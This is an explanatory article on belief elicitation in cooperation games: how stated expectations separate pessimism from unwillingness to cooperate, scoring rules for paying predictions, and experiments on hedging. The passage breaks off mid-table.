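# Belief Elicitation in Cooperation Games: Separating Expectations About Co-Players from Willingness to Cooperate

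## What a defection can and cannot show

Belief elicitation means asking participants in an experiment what they expect to happen, usually as a probability or a number, alongside the choices they make. In a cooperation game, a player can give something up to benefit others (cooperate) or hold back (defect), and participants are mostly asked what they expect the other players to do. Experimental economists developed the method with human players, and researchers have more recently asked language models the same question.

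Researchers ask players what they expect their co-players to do because a defection alone doesn't show why a player defected. The player may not want to cooperate, or may be willing to cooperate but expect the other player to defect.

### Three games and two kinds of belief

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. For example, in the version that *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave to language models, each player earns 5 points for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator earns 2.

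The linear public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of n players receives an endowment y and decides how much of it, g, to put into a common pot. Player i then earns

xᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), where 1/n < a < 1.

The marginal return, a, is the amount each player gets back for every unit that anyone contributes. A contributor loses money on each unit because a is below 1, but the group as a whole gains because a is above 1/n. With four players and a marginal return of 0.5, a typical laboratory setting, contributing one unit costs the contributor half a unit and yields two units across the group. If there are only two players and they must give everything or nothing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, as Fehr and Schmidt pointed out in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). It is a slightly special case because cooperating lowers a player's payoff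 by the same amount whatever the other player does, whereas in the example game it lowers the payoff by 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

In the trust game, a first mover gives some money to a second mover, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second mover decides how much to return. The game resembles a sequential prisoner's dilemma with more than two options at each step. Only the first mover has to guess what the other player will do, because the second mover has already seen the first mover's choice.

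A first-order belief is a player's estimate of what a co-player will do, for instance "there is a 60 percent chance that the other player will cooperate". A second-order belief is a player's estimate of what the co-player expects them to do. Someone who returns money in the trust game to avoid disappointing the sender acts on a second-order belief, because the disappointment depends on how much the sender expected back. The basic difficulty arises with first-order beliefs alone.

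### One choice, two unknowns

A player's choice depends on both what the player wants and what the player expects, so an observer who sees only the choice cannot separate the two. Economists call this an identification problem, and Manski (2002), in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games*, posed it for simple games in which one player proposes and another responds. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, retell the argument with the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers to split a sum and a responder can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A proposer who offers half may care about fairness, or may care only about money and fear that the responder will reject anything less. Collecting more offers does not help to distinguish these motives, because both lead to the same offer.

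One way to infer preferences from choices is to assume that players' expectations are correct, which economists call rational expectations. But *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* points out that if the experiment aims to learn how many people are of each type, this assumes that the players already know what the researcher is trying to find out. Without this assumption, the method proposed there can put bounds on the share of each type but cannot in general determine it exactly.

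The other option is to ask players what they expect. *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008) asked 377 ultimatum-game proposers from a representative Dutch panel to estimate how many people out of 100 would accept (or, for some proposers, reject) each of eight possible offers. On average, the estimates were far from the real acceptance rates. A model that used the stated estimates predicted the proposers' offers better than one that assumed correct expectations. This is decent evidence that the answers carry information, although the ultimatum game is about bargaining, not cooperation.

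In the same data, proposers who were optimistic about acceptance also tended to be less bothered by ending up with less than the other player. Beliefs and preferences were correlated, so a researcher who compares optimists with pessimists is also comparing people who tend to have different preferences.

### The example game worked through

Let p be the probability that a player gives to the co-player cooperating. For a player who cares only about their own points, cooperating costs 2 if the co-player cooperates (5 instead of 7) and 1 if the co-player defects (2 instead of 3). The expected gain from cooperating is

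p(−2) + (1 − p)(−1) = −1 − p,

which is negative at every p. Nothing this player could learn about the other would change the choice. Good news even makes things slightly worse, since there is more to gain from exploiting a cooperator.

Many people are not like this. In a later survey of the research on social preferences, Fehr counts purely self-interested subjects as a minority. A standard way to describe the rest is the inequity aversion of Fehr and Schmidt, in which a player dislikes unequal outcomes in either direction. With two players, the value of an outcome to player i is

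Uᵢ = xᵢ − α·max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β·max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

Here α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Economists often call these "envy" and "guilt".

Set both to 0.6. Exploiting a cooperator now brings 7 points and a lead of 5, worth 7 − 0.6 × 5 = 4 to this player, which is less than the 5 from mutual cooperation. Being exploited brings 2 points and a deficit of 5, worth −1. Outcomes where both players earn the same keep their face value. The expected gain from cooperating is then

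p(−2 + 5 × 0.6) + (1 − p)(−1 − 5 × 0.6) = p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only when p is above 0.8. That figure is this player's cooperation threshold, the lowest probability of the co-player cooperating at which the player prefers to cooperate. (At exactly 0.8 the two options are worth the same.) The general formula in Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, gives the same number.

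At p = 0.6, the inequity-averse player and the selfish player both defect. At p = 0.9, the inequity-averse player cooperates and the selfish player still defects. Their preferences also differ at p = 0.6, but the difference affects their choices only when the belief is more optimistic.

The threshold depends on envy as well as guilt. With guilt held at 0.6, raising envy to 1 raises the threshold to about 0.86. Raising envy to 4, the value Fehr and Schmidt gave the most envious tenth of people, raises it to about 0.95. A player with that much envy would cooperate with a co-player who was certain to cooperate, but would defect after hearing that nine in ten people cooperate.

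A guilt parameter of 0.6 is on the high side. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average of 0.331 for guilt and 0.467 for envy. In the example game, a player whose guilt parameter is below 0.4 defects whatever they expect the other to do, because the 2 extra points from exploiting a cooperator outweigh the discomfort of a 5-point lead. A player with the average values therefore defects even when certain that the other will cooperate. But the estimates vary a great deal between people, and Fehr and Schmidt put 40 percent of the population at 0.6.

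Fehr and Schmidt derived that 40 percent from offers in ultimatum games by assuming that proposers knew how likely responders were to reject. Manski's argument gives reason to doubt that assumption. Some of the people they counted as averse to being ahead may have been selfish but afraid of rejection.

Players can also be unselfish without being averse to inequity. Hashidate considers a pure altruist, who adds some fraction (the weight) of the co-player's points to their own and does not care about equality. If the co-player defects, cooperating lowers the altruist's own score by 1 point and raises the co-player's by 4 (from 3 to 7), so it is worthwhile at any weight above 1/4. If the co-player cooperates, the altruist loses 2 points by cooperating and the co-player gains only 3, so the weight has to be above 2/3. A player with a weight above 2/3 cooperates whatever they expect the co-player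 to do, while a player with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 cooperates only when their expectation of cooperation is low enough.

| Player in the example game | Expected gain from cooperating | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −1 − p | defects | defects |
| Inequity-averse, 0.6 on both parameters | 5p − 4 | defects | cooperates |
| Altruist, weight 0.5 | 1 − 1.5p | cooperates | defects |
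| Altruist, weight 0.8 | 2.2 − 1.8p | cooperates | cooperates |

All four possible patterns occur, so a researcher who knows both a player's choice and the belief behind it still cannot identify the player's type from a single move. A defection at p = 0.6 is consistent with a selfish or an inequity-averse player, and a defection at p = 0.9 is consistent with a selfish player or a half-hearted altruist.

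### Reading a choice against an expectation

A stated belief still considerably narrows the possible explanations for a defection, especially for conditional cooperators, the type that interests most researchers in this field. These players, such as the inequity-averse player in the example, cooperate more when they know or expect that others will cooperate more.

| | Player cooperates | Player defects |
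|---|---|---|
| **Expects cooperation** | Fits conditional willingness. An unconditional altruist would do the same. | Counts against conditional willingness. |
| **Expects defection** | Suggests a motive that does not depend on the other's cooperation, such as altruism. | Ambiguous. A selfish player and a disappointed conditional cooperator both end up here. |

How much a defection shows about willingness to cooperate depends on what the player expected. A player who expects cooperation and defects anyway has declined to cooperate in the situation where a conditional cooperator should, whereas defection by a player who expects defection is almost no evidence about willingness. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.2 always defected in the final round of a 20-round game against generous partners, but that move alone does not show whether it expected them to cooperate.

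"Expects cooperation" has to mean that the player gives cooperation a probability above their own threshold, which nobody knows in advance. A stated belief of 0.85 is high enough for the player with 0.6 on both parameters but too low for the one with an envy of 4. Researchers therefore also measure willingness to cooperate directly, for instance with a contribution schedule, in which players state how much they would contribute at each possible average contribution by the others.

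A player's confidence in their estimate can also affect their choice. In Hashidate's model, a player who distrusts their own estimate acts on a more pessimistic version of it. Two players with the same preferences and the same stated probability can therefore choose differently if one is less sure of that probability. The idea is theoretical so far, but an observer could easily mistake such caution for selfishness. The stated belief also might not cause the choice at all, if players first decide what to do and then assume others are inclined to do the same.

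Cooperation can mislead in the same way as defection, because a selfish player who is moderately hopeful about the other player can look generous. Suppose the example game is played in sequence and the first mover is selfish. Defecting brings 3 points, assuming that the second mover answers defection with defection. Cooperating brings 5 points if the second mover reciprocates and 2 otherwise. The first mover therefore expects to do better by cooperating if he or she puts the chance of reciprocation above one in three.

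The problem also persists in large samples. In the public goods experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round, but the share of people who are unwilling to contribute could be smaller than that. Their model predicts almost universal free riding in a typical experiment of this kind (four players, marginal return 0.5), even though it assumes that 40 percent of people would contribute if everyone else in the group did. A single committed free rider is enough to make the other three hold back, once they know that one is present. The chance that four people drawn at random are all willing is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent. The model may well be wrong about the 40 percent, for the reason given above, but the contributions alone could not show that.

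### Why the difference matters

Defection caused by pessimism needs a different remedy from defection caused by unwillingness. Suppose two inequity-averse players have thresholds of 0.8, and each puts the chance that the other will cooperate at 0.6. Both defect, and each sees the other's defection, which seems to confirm their pessimism. If a credible promise or news of how earlier players behaved raises both beliefs to 0.9, both cooperate, even though their preferences and the payoffs haven't changed. Two selfish players would still defect after the same news, and only different payoffs would help.

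Punishment is one way to change the payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt describe a public goods experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which players could pay to fine one another after seeing the contributions. Roughly 80 percent contributed their whole endowment in the final round, while most of the same people contributed little or nothing in the version without fines. Fines give unwilling players an incentive to contribute, but they also give willing players a reason to expect more from everyone else, so the result has the same two explanations as before.

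Reassuring a player that the co-player will cooperate can also lead that player to defect. The altruist with a weight of 0.5 cooperates at p = 0.6 but defects at p = 0.9, because a player gives up more by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector, and the co-player gains less from it. How common such people are is an empirical question, but a researcher who assumes that every defector is either selfish or pessimistic will miss them.

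Telling these cases apart takes several steps, roughly in this order:

1. Choose the question about co-players, and decide whether and how to pay for accurate answers.
2. Keep the prediction task from distorting play, through its timing or through the money attached to it.
3. Measure how willing each player is to cooperate at different levels of cooperation by others.
4. Test whether the stated beliefs govern the choices.
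5. Compare the stated beliefs with what the co-players did.

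## Choosing a payment rule for predictions about co-players

Economists usually pay players for accurate predictions, so that a careless or dishonest answer costs them money. They calculate the payment with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the prediction with what happened. Each rule fits a particular kind of question, so the researcher must first decide what the players should predict.

### What to ask for

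In a game with two actions, a researcher can ask how likely the co-player is to cooperate, or what share of the other participants cooperated. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* (Healy) recommends the probability question because its answer is a single number. A belief about a share is a distribution (some chance that 30 percent cooperated, some chance that 31 percent did, and so on), so the researcher must also choose which feature of it to ask for. *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of elicitation methods by Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), leans towards asking about the share when many people make the same decision, since people seem to understand frequencies better than probabilities.

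Asking for a probability rather than a share has a clear advantage for separating pessimism from unwillingness in a two-player game. A cooperation threshold is also a probability, so the researcher can compare the two numbers directly. Converting a share into a probability afterwards is risky. Healy points to work by Leo and Stelnicki in which people's beliefs about shares and probabilities were not consistent with each other under probability theory.

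In a public goods game, players often choose among many contribution levels, and it is natural to ask how much a player expects the others to contribute on average. Suppose a player with one co-player thinks the co-player will give 20 with 60 percent probability and nothing otherwise. The most likely contribution is 20, but the mean of this belief is 12, an amount the player is sure the co-player won't give. A player asked for a "best guess" could report either number, and the payment rule determines which one pays better. Healy advises against asking for the mean, because it has to be calculated and paying for it properly requires extra assumptions.

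Players can also report the full distribution by stating a probability for each of several ranges of contributions. The researcher then draws one range at random and pays for that answer. This takes longer, but it shows whether a player who expects an average contribution of 12 has in mind a group of moderate contributors or a mixture of full contributors and free riders.

The simplest option is to ask players which action their co-player will most likely choose and pay a prize for a correct answer. The answer shows only whether a player thinks the probability that the co-player will cooperate is above or below one half. In the example game, the inequity-averse player has a threshold of 0.8 for cooperating. This player would answer "cooperate" at a belief of either 0.6 or 0.9, but would defect at 0.6 and cooperate at 0.9.

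### The quadratic rule

The most widely used rule for probabilities goes back to Brier, who published it in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. Let p be the probability that a player really gives to the co-player cooperating, and r the probability that the player reports. The score is

1 − (1 − r)² if the co-player cooperates, and

1 − r² if the co-player defects.

The player loses the squared distance between the report and what happened, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The expected score is

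p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p. Misreporting therefore lowers the expected score by (r − p)². A scoring rule is called proper if an honest report gives the highest expected score.

Some sensible-looking rules are not proper, including the linear rule, under which a player who reports a probability r of cooperation scores r if the co-player cooperates and 1 − r if not. A player whose belief is 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average by reporting it honestly, but 0.8 by claiming to be certain. The logarithmic rule, which bases the score on the logarithm of the probability the player gave to the actual outcome, is proper. But a player who assigns zero probability to an outcome that then happens loses an infinite amount, so experimenters have to rule out the most extreme answers.

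Under the quadratic rule, players maximize their expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but only by a small margin. A player with a belief of 0.8 expects a score of 0.84 from reporting 0.8, 0.83 from reporting 0.7 and 0.75 from reporting 0.5. If a perfect score is worth $8, reporting 0.7 costs the player 8 cents on average, and answering 50 percent without any thought costs 72 cents. Switching to another proper rule would not fix this, because Schlag and colleagues prove that every other proper rule with the same minimum and maximum payment has weaker incentives than the quadratic rule around at least one belief.

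### Risk aversion

Higher stakes would make misreporting more expensive, but they would also give players more reason to avoid risk. The derivation assumes that players are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average score. If a player believes the chance of cooperation is 0.8, an honest report earns 0.96 if the co-player cooperates and 0.36 otherwise, while a report of 0.5 earns 0.75 either way. A player who dislikes risk will give up some expected earnings to bring the two payments closer together. If the player values money by its square root, a standard way to represent risk aversion, the best report falls from 0.80 to about 0.74.

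This can make a consistent player look inconsistent. The same person does best to report about 0.78 when his or her belief is 0.85. If this person's cooperation threshold is 0.8, he or she cooperates while reporting a belief that implies defection.

One remedy is to measure the distortion and correct for it. Offerman and co-authors, whose method Schlag and colleagues describe, first asked participants about dice rolls with known probabilities and measured how far each report was from the true probability. They could then use these differences to infer participants' beliefs from their reports about unknown events. But many participants reported exactly 0.5 for a whole range of intermediate probabilities, so a report of 0.5 could not be matched to a single belief. Lowering the stakes is easier, and Armantier and Treich found that distortions were smaller when stakes were low, but low stakes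 also weaken the reason for paying at all.

The derivation also assumes that the co-player's choice affects the player only through the payment for the prediction, but that choice affects the player's payoff from the game too.

### Paying with a chance of a prize

The usual way around risk aversion is to pay in chances of winning instead of amounts of money. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed the version that many experimenters now prefer. For a prediction about a co-player it works like this:

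1. The player reports a probability r that the co-player will cooperate.
2. After the co-player has moved, the experimenter calculates the squared error, which is (1 − r)² after cooperation and r² after defection.
3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1.
4. The player wins a fixed prize if the squared error is smaller than the random number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing.

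The chance of winning the larger prize is 1 minus the squared error, the same formula as the quadratic score. A player who believes 0.8 and reports it has a 96 percent chance of winning if the co-player cooperates and a 36 percent chance otherwise, for an overall chance of 84 percent. Since there are only two possible payments, a cautious player cannot aim for a safe amount in between. Anyone who prefers the larger prize should maximise the chance of winning it, however much they dislike risk.

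The argument assumes that players combine the chances correctly. A player who believes the co-player is 80 percent likely to cooperate must treat "96 percent if the co-player cooperates, 36 percent if not" as equivalent to a single 84 percent chance. In the *ExpEcon Methods* course slides, Healy (2026) describes the experimental evidence for this assumption as mostly negative, except for scoring-rule experiments such as Hossain and Okui's.

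Healy prefers a price list, which doesn't require the assumption. On each of its 100 rows, the player chooses between $8 if the co-player cooperates and a lottery that pays $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1 percent on the first row to 100 percent on the last. A player who thinks the co-player is 80 percent likely to cooperate prefers to bet on the co-player until the stated chance reaches 80 percent, and prefers the lottery after that. The experimenter then picks one row at random and carries out the player's choice on it. Players only need to pick the option they prefer on each row.

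However, the price list does not strengthen the incentive to report honestly. By Healy's formula, a player with a belief of 0.8 wins 82 percent of the time after reporting honestly and 81.5 percent after reporting 0.7.

### Do the incentives produce honest reports?

A payment rule can be proper in theory and still fail to get truthful reports from real people. This is difficult to test because nobody can observe a person's true belief. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, therefore asked participants to report probabilities they had just been given.

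In each of ten rounds, University of Pittsburgh undergraduates saw the chance that a random draw would select a red urn instead of a blue one, for instance 3 in 10, and then had to report it. An $8 prize was at stake under the binarized rule. Later guesses in each round also required them to learn from coloured balls. The experimenters told everyone that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning. The groups, each of about 60 people, differed in how much else they learned about the payment.

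| What participants knew about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a description of the procedure in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Full numbers, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Full numbers, without the calculator | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Showing people the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. The errors were large, averaging about 17 percentage points, and in the group with full numbers and no calculator, most were towards 50 percent. One participant explained that reporting 50–50 gave a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Risk aversion does not seem to be the cause, since risk attitudes measured in a separate task did not predict false reports. Another group started without the numbers but saw their chance of winning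 after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose between pairs of winning chances, without mentioning beliefs. Most did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. These people had no prediction task to misunderstand, so the incentives themselves seem to be the problem.

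Reports that drift towards 50 percent can lead researchers to mistake unwillingness to cooperate for pessimism, or the reverse. Suppose a player believes that cooperation is 90 percent likely, defects anyway and reports 75 percent. A researcher who applies a threshold of 80 percent will classify this player as pessimistic, when the player is in fact unwilling to cooperate. In a comparison of two groups, the drift makes their expectations look more alike than they are. If one group cooperates less because it is more pessimistic, a researcher who adjusts for the stated beliefs will adjust too little and attribute the remaining difference to preferences.

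Danz and colleagues showed the group-level mistake when they repeated an experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Among participants who did not see the numbers, men rated their chance of winning 15 points higher than women with the same performance did. Adjusting for this confidence cut the gender gap in entry from about 26 points to 15. Among those who saw the numbers, the gap in stated confidence was only 4 points, and adjusting for it did not reduce the gap in entry. A researcher with only the second group's answers would have concluded that confidence did not contribute to the gap in entry.

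### A disputed result

Healy reports a study with Kagel that did not find this pattern. Pairs of participants had to agree on a report by chat, so that the experimenters could read their reasons. Ten teams under the binarized rule experimented with the on-screen calculator, mostly on questions that were hard or had no obvious answer, but hardly any team under either the binarized rule or the price list discussed departing from their beliefs. A University of Queensland notice for a talk by Healy on the project attributes the errors to mistakes and to people who never formed a precise belief.

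Under the binarized rule, 96.6 percent of individuals correctly answered an easy question whose true answer was 60 percent. This is weaker evidence against Danz and colleagues than it looks, because an answer of 60 leaves little room to drift towards 50, and their participants also did fairly well when the true answer was exactly 50. Healy then ran an online follow-up closer to their design, with about 100 people per group, and again did not reproduce their result. Healy's participants typed a number instead of clicking on a slider, and the screens and payment scaling also differed, so the effect may depend on how experimenters present the task. A *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the drift towards the centre, but it reanalysed the original data, so it doesn't show whether other participants behave the same way.

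The two sides nearly agree on what to do. Healy would explain the payment in the instructions and leave it off the decision screen. Danz and colleagues got nearly the lowest rate of false reports with a short description in words. They are uneasy about relying on this, because incentives are meant to work by people responding to them. They would rather ask a coarser question with starker differences in payoff. For example, if a theory predicts that players change their action once they think an opponent's move is more than 30 percent likely, the researcher can ask only whether their belief is above 30 percent.

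A single row of the price list does this for the example game. The player chooses between $10 if the co-player cooperates and an 80 percent chance of $10. Someone who believes that cooperation is 90 percent likely gives up 10 percentage points of their chance of winning by choosing wrongly, but would give up only one point by reporting 0.8 under the binarized rule. However, the researcher needs to know the threshold, which differs from player to player. A short list of perhaps five rows would place each belief within a range and keep most of the advantage.

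### Predictions by players and by observers

A co-player's move, unlike a draw between urns, has no announced probability. Palfrey and Wang (2007), in *On Eliciting Beliefs in Strategic Games*, compared scoring rules using predictions of real play. The game was a version of matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so players could not gain by cooperating. In an earlier experiment by Nyarko and Schotter, players had predicted their opponent's next move for money under the quadratic rule. Palfrey and Wang replayed rounds from that experiment to 48 Princeton students, who had tried the game but had no stake in the moves they were predicting. They paid a third of the students under each of three rules.

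| Who predicted, and under which rule | Average distance of predictions from 50% | Correlation with actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Players, quadratic | 22.2 points | 0.022 |
| Observers, quadratic | 16.4 points | 0.135 |
| Observers, logarithmic | 10.2 points | 0.085 |
| Observers, linear | 19.4 points | −0.085 |

The linear rule produced extreme answers, as theory predicts, and a third of the predictions were at 10 or 90 percent, the lowest and highest values the experimenters allowed. More surprisingly, answers under the quadratic and logarithmic rules clearly differed from each other, although both rules are proper. Palfrey and Wang argue that ordinary risk aversion cannot account for this difference and leave it unexplained. Until someone explains it, comparing average beliefs between studies that used different rules is unsafe.

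Palfrey and Wang also conclude that predictions by players with a stake in the outcome deserve caution, and suggest that players may report whatever justifies their own move. Their data are consistent with this, but also with honest error, since overconfident players would give extreme and wrong answers under any payment rule. The gap in accuracy is less certain than the gap in extremeness. With only 140 player predictions, chance alone could produce a correlation of 0.02 even if players predicted as well as the observers did.

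Healy and Kagel also tried the linear rule, and in preliminary results only one of more than 30 participants mentioned that exaggerating would earn more, and that person's partner dismissed the idea. Experience may explain why Palfrey and Wang's observers behaved differently, since each made predictions for 35 rounds and saw the outcome every time. In an older experiment by Nelson and Bessler, which Healy summarises, reports under a linear and a proper rule were alike in early rounds and diverged later, which fits this explanation. An improper rule may therefore do little harm in a one-shot game but considerable harm in a long one.

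### Is it worth paying at all?

The alternative is to pay players nothing, or a flat fee, for stating their beliefs. Players in cooperation games have a particular reason to answer dishonestly, because defectors can excuse their choice by claiming they expected others to defect. Schlag and colleagues say this could happen in prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and trust games, though they found no direct evidence that it does. Players may also click through the question without thinking. In a public goods experiment by Offerman and co-authors, half of the participants said they would have reported different beliefs without payment, often because another answer was easier to give.

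Evidence on whether payment makes predictions more accurate is mixed. Among the studies that Schlag and colleagues collected, Wang found that predictions under the quadratic rule were closer to actual behaviour than unpaid ones, but Hollard and co-authors found the reverse. Payment may have a greater effect on how closely choices match stated beliefs. In *Belief Elicitation*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2011) compared unpaid questions with five incentivised methods in a two-player game, and players' choices matched their stated beliefs more closely when predictions were paid. Gächter and Renner's public goods experiment supports the same conclusion. However, a closer match does not prove that the reports were more honest, because payment may also have made people think harder about the game or adjust their stated beliefs to fit their choices.

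A recent online comparison makes elaborate payment rules look less worthwhile. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that the binarized rule and a mechanism related to the price list took significantly more mental effort than an unpaid question. The research network's summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, adds that the theoretical benefits of complex methods did not always bring better data. But that comparison elicited beliefs about probabilities set by the experimenters. Participants had no defection to excuse, so the result may not carry over to cooperation games.

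A prize for a close guess avoids much of the complexity. The player names a number and wins $10 if the truth lies within, say, two units of it. People understand this at once, and risk aversion does not affect the answer because there is only one prize. But the best answer is the centre of the four-unit range most likely to contain the truth, which may be far from the mean. A player who sees a 60% chance that a co-player will contribute 20 and a 40% chance of nothing should guess near 20, even though the mean is 12.

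A scoring rule can also be useful without payment, because people can learn from it what counts as a good answer. That may be its main use with language models, since they aren't paid.

### Matching the rule to the study

Schlag and colleagues would leave belief questions unpaid when participants are fresh, the question is simple and nobody has a reason to misreport. In a cooperation game, some participants usually do have a reason to misreport, so some payment is the safer default. The choice of payment rule depends on how the researcher will use the reported beliefs.

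| Purpose | Question and payment | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact probability matters in a two-action game | Probability of cooperation, through a price list explained only in the instructions | Takes time to explain, and small misreports cost almost nothing |
| Theory gives a threshold | Choice between a prize if the co-player cooperates and the same prize with the threshold probability | Players have different thresholds |
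| Players choose among many contributions | Guess at the others' average, with a prize for a close guess | Gives the most likely value, which may differ from the mean |
| The spread of expectations matters | A probability for each range of contributions, with payment for one range at random | Slow and tiring |
| A short online study with beliefs as a side question | Unpaid probability | Answers may be careless, and making excuses costs nothing |

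The plain quadratic rule, paid in money, is still defensible for comparing two groups that are equally risk-averse, because it distorts their reported beliefs in similar ways. It is a poor choice for comparing groups that differ in their attitudes to risk, as men and women may.

A researcher can test any payment rule within the study by showing half of the participants the detailed incentives and telling the other half only that accurate answers pay best. If the informed half reports beliefs closer to 50 percent than the other half does, the incentives are probably distorting the answers. The test needs a larger sample, but it works without knowing the true probability, which is never known for a co-player's next move.

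## Paying for predictions and game choices without inviting hedging

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns more if the co-player cooperates. If the experimenter also pays for accurate predictions, the player can insure against defection by reporting a lower chance of cooperation than they expect, since that prediction pays more if the co-player defects. Economists call this hedging, and it can distort both the stated belief and the choice in the game.

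### Insuring a choice with a prediction

Suppose a conditional cooperator in the example game has a threshold of 0.5, thinks the co-player is 60 percent likely to cooperate, and therefore cooperates. The game pays this player 5 points if the co-player cooperates and 2 if not. The experimenter adds up to 5 points for the prediction under the quadratic rule.

| Reported chance of cooperation | Total if the co-player cooperates | Total if the co-player defects | Average, given a belief of 0.6 |
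|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 5 + 4.2 = 9.2 | 2 + 3.2 = 5.2 | 7.6 |
| 0.4 | 5 + 3.2 = 8.2 | 2 + 4.2 = 6.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 5 + 1.8 = 6.8 | 2 + 4.8 = 6.8 | 6.8 |

Reporting 0.4 halves the gap between the good and the bad outcome and lowers the average payoff by only 0.2 points. Reporting 0.2 removes the risk. A researcher who believes the report of 0.4 sees a participant who cooperates despite expecting the co-player to defect, and will probably mistake this conditional cooperator for an altruist.

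Defectors also have an incentive to hedge. They earn 7 points against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, so they can insure themselves against the lower payoff by understating the chance that their co-player cooperates. Hedging therefore makes both cooperators and defectors look more pessimistic than they are, and an unwilling player who hedges looks like a conditional cooperator who defected because they expected their co-player to defect.

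The effect can be small. If the cooperator in the table values total earnings by their square root, the best report is about 0.54. Risk aversion would lower this player's report to about 0.58 even if only the prediction paid, so hedging lowers it by a further four percentage points.

### A test in a sequential prisoner's dilemma

*Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) reports the first direct test of whether people hedge in this way. In its game, the first mover could defect, which gave both players 10 units, or cooperate. If the first mover cooperated, the second mover could also cooperate, which gave each player 14 units, or defect and take 17, which left the first mover with 7. Since defecting guaranteed 10 units, insurance against betrayal would make cooperating more attractive to a cautious first mover.

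Sixty students in London each did three things without any feedback in between:

1. They chose what to do as second mover if the first mover cooperated.
2. They guessed how many of the nine others in their session had chosen to cooperate as second mover, for up to 15 units under the quadratic rule.
3. They chose what to do as first mover.

Half of the participants were in a "hedging-prone" group that earned money for both the game and the guess. The other half were in a "hedging-proof" group, where a fair random draw decided whether they were paid for the game or the guess. Each unit was worth twice as much in this group to keep expected incentives equal.

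| | Both tasks paid | One task paid at random |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperated as first mover | 16 | 17 |
| Average guess by those who cooperated (out of 9) | 6.13 | 6.18 |
| Average guess by those who defected | 2.64 | 2.69 |

If people had hedged, the first group should have had more cooperators, or cooperators with lower guesses. It had neither, and nobody mentioned hedging in a questionnaire afterwards. About 30 percent of each group said they had moved their guess towards the middle to reduce risk, but this concerned only the guess, not their choice in the game.

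This evidence is reassuring but limited. With only 16 or 17 cooperators in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of one person in the average guess. The incentive to hedge was also weak, since a player with typical risk aversion would gain from hedging only within a narrow range of beliefs.

An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2008), included a test with a more obvious hedge. Thirty-eight people could keep 10 units or invest them in one of nine imaginary stocks, which paid 14 if it did well and 7 if it did badly. They also guessed how many of the nine would do well, and the experimenters paid for both tasks. Each stock had a 51 percent chance of doing well, so the best honest guess was five, but an investor with even slight risk aversion should have guessed four to hedge.

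Only two of the 25 investors guessed four, while four guessed six, which increased their risk. Four of the 13 people who did not invest also guessed four. The wrong guesses therefore look like mistakes, and the 2008 paper concluded that hedging was not a serious concern.

### Where people did hedge

The 2010 paper gives less reason for optimism, because it adds a game in which the opportunity to hedge is obvious. Two players each choose X or Y. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing; otherwise, the one who chose X gets 16 units and the one who chose Y gets 14. Each player also predicts the other's choice and says how certain they are. A prediction made with full certainty earns 15 units if it is correct and nothing if it is wrong.

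A player who chooses X and predicts Y with full certainty gets 31 units if the other player chooses Y and nothing if the other player chooses X. A player who chooses X and also predicts X gets 16 units if the other player chooses Y and 15 if the other player chooses X. In Copenhagen, Blanco and colleagues again compared paying for both tasks with paying for one at random. A third group also read a paragraph explaining that a good result in one task could not make up for a bad result in the other.

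| | Both tasks paid | One at random | One at random, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 26 | 48 |
| Chose a letter and predicted the same letter with full certainty | 13 (32.5%) | 4 (15.4%) | 8 (16.7%) |
| Described the hedge in the questionnaire | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Did both | 11 | 0 | 0 |

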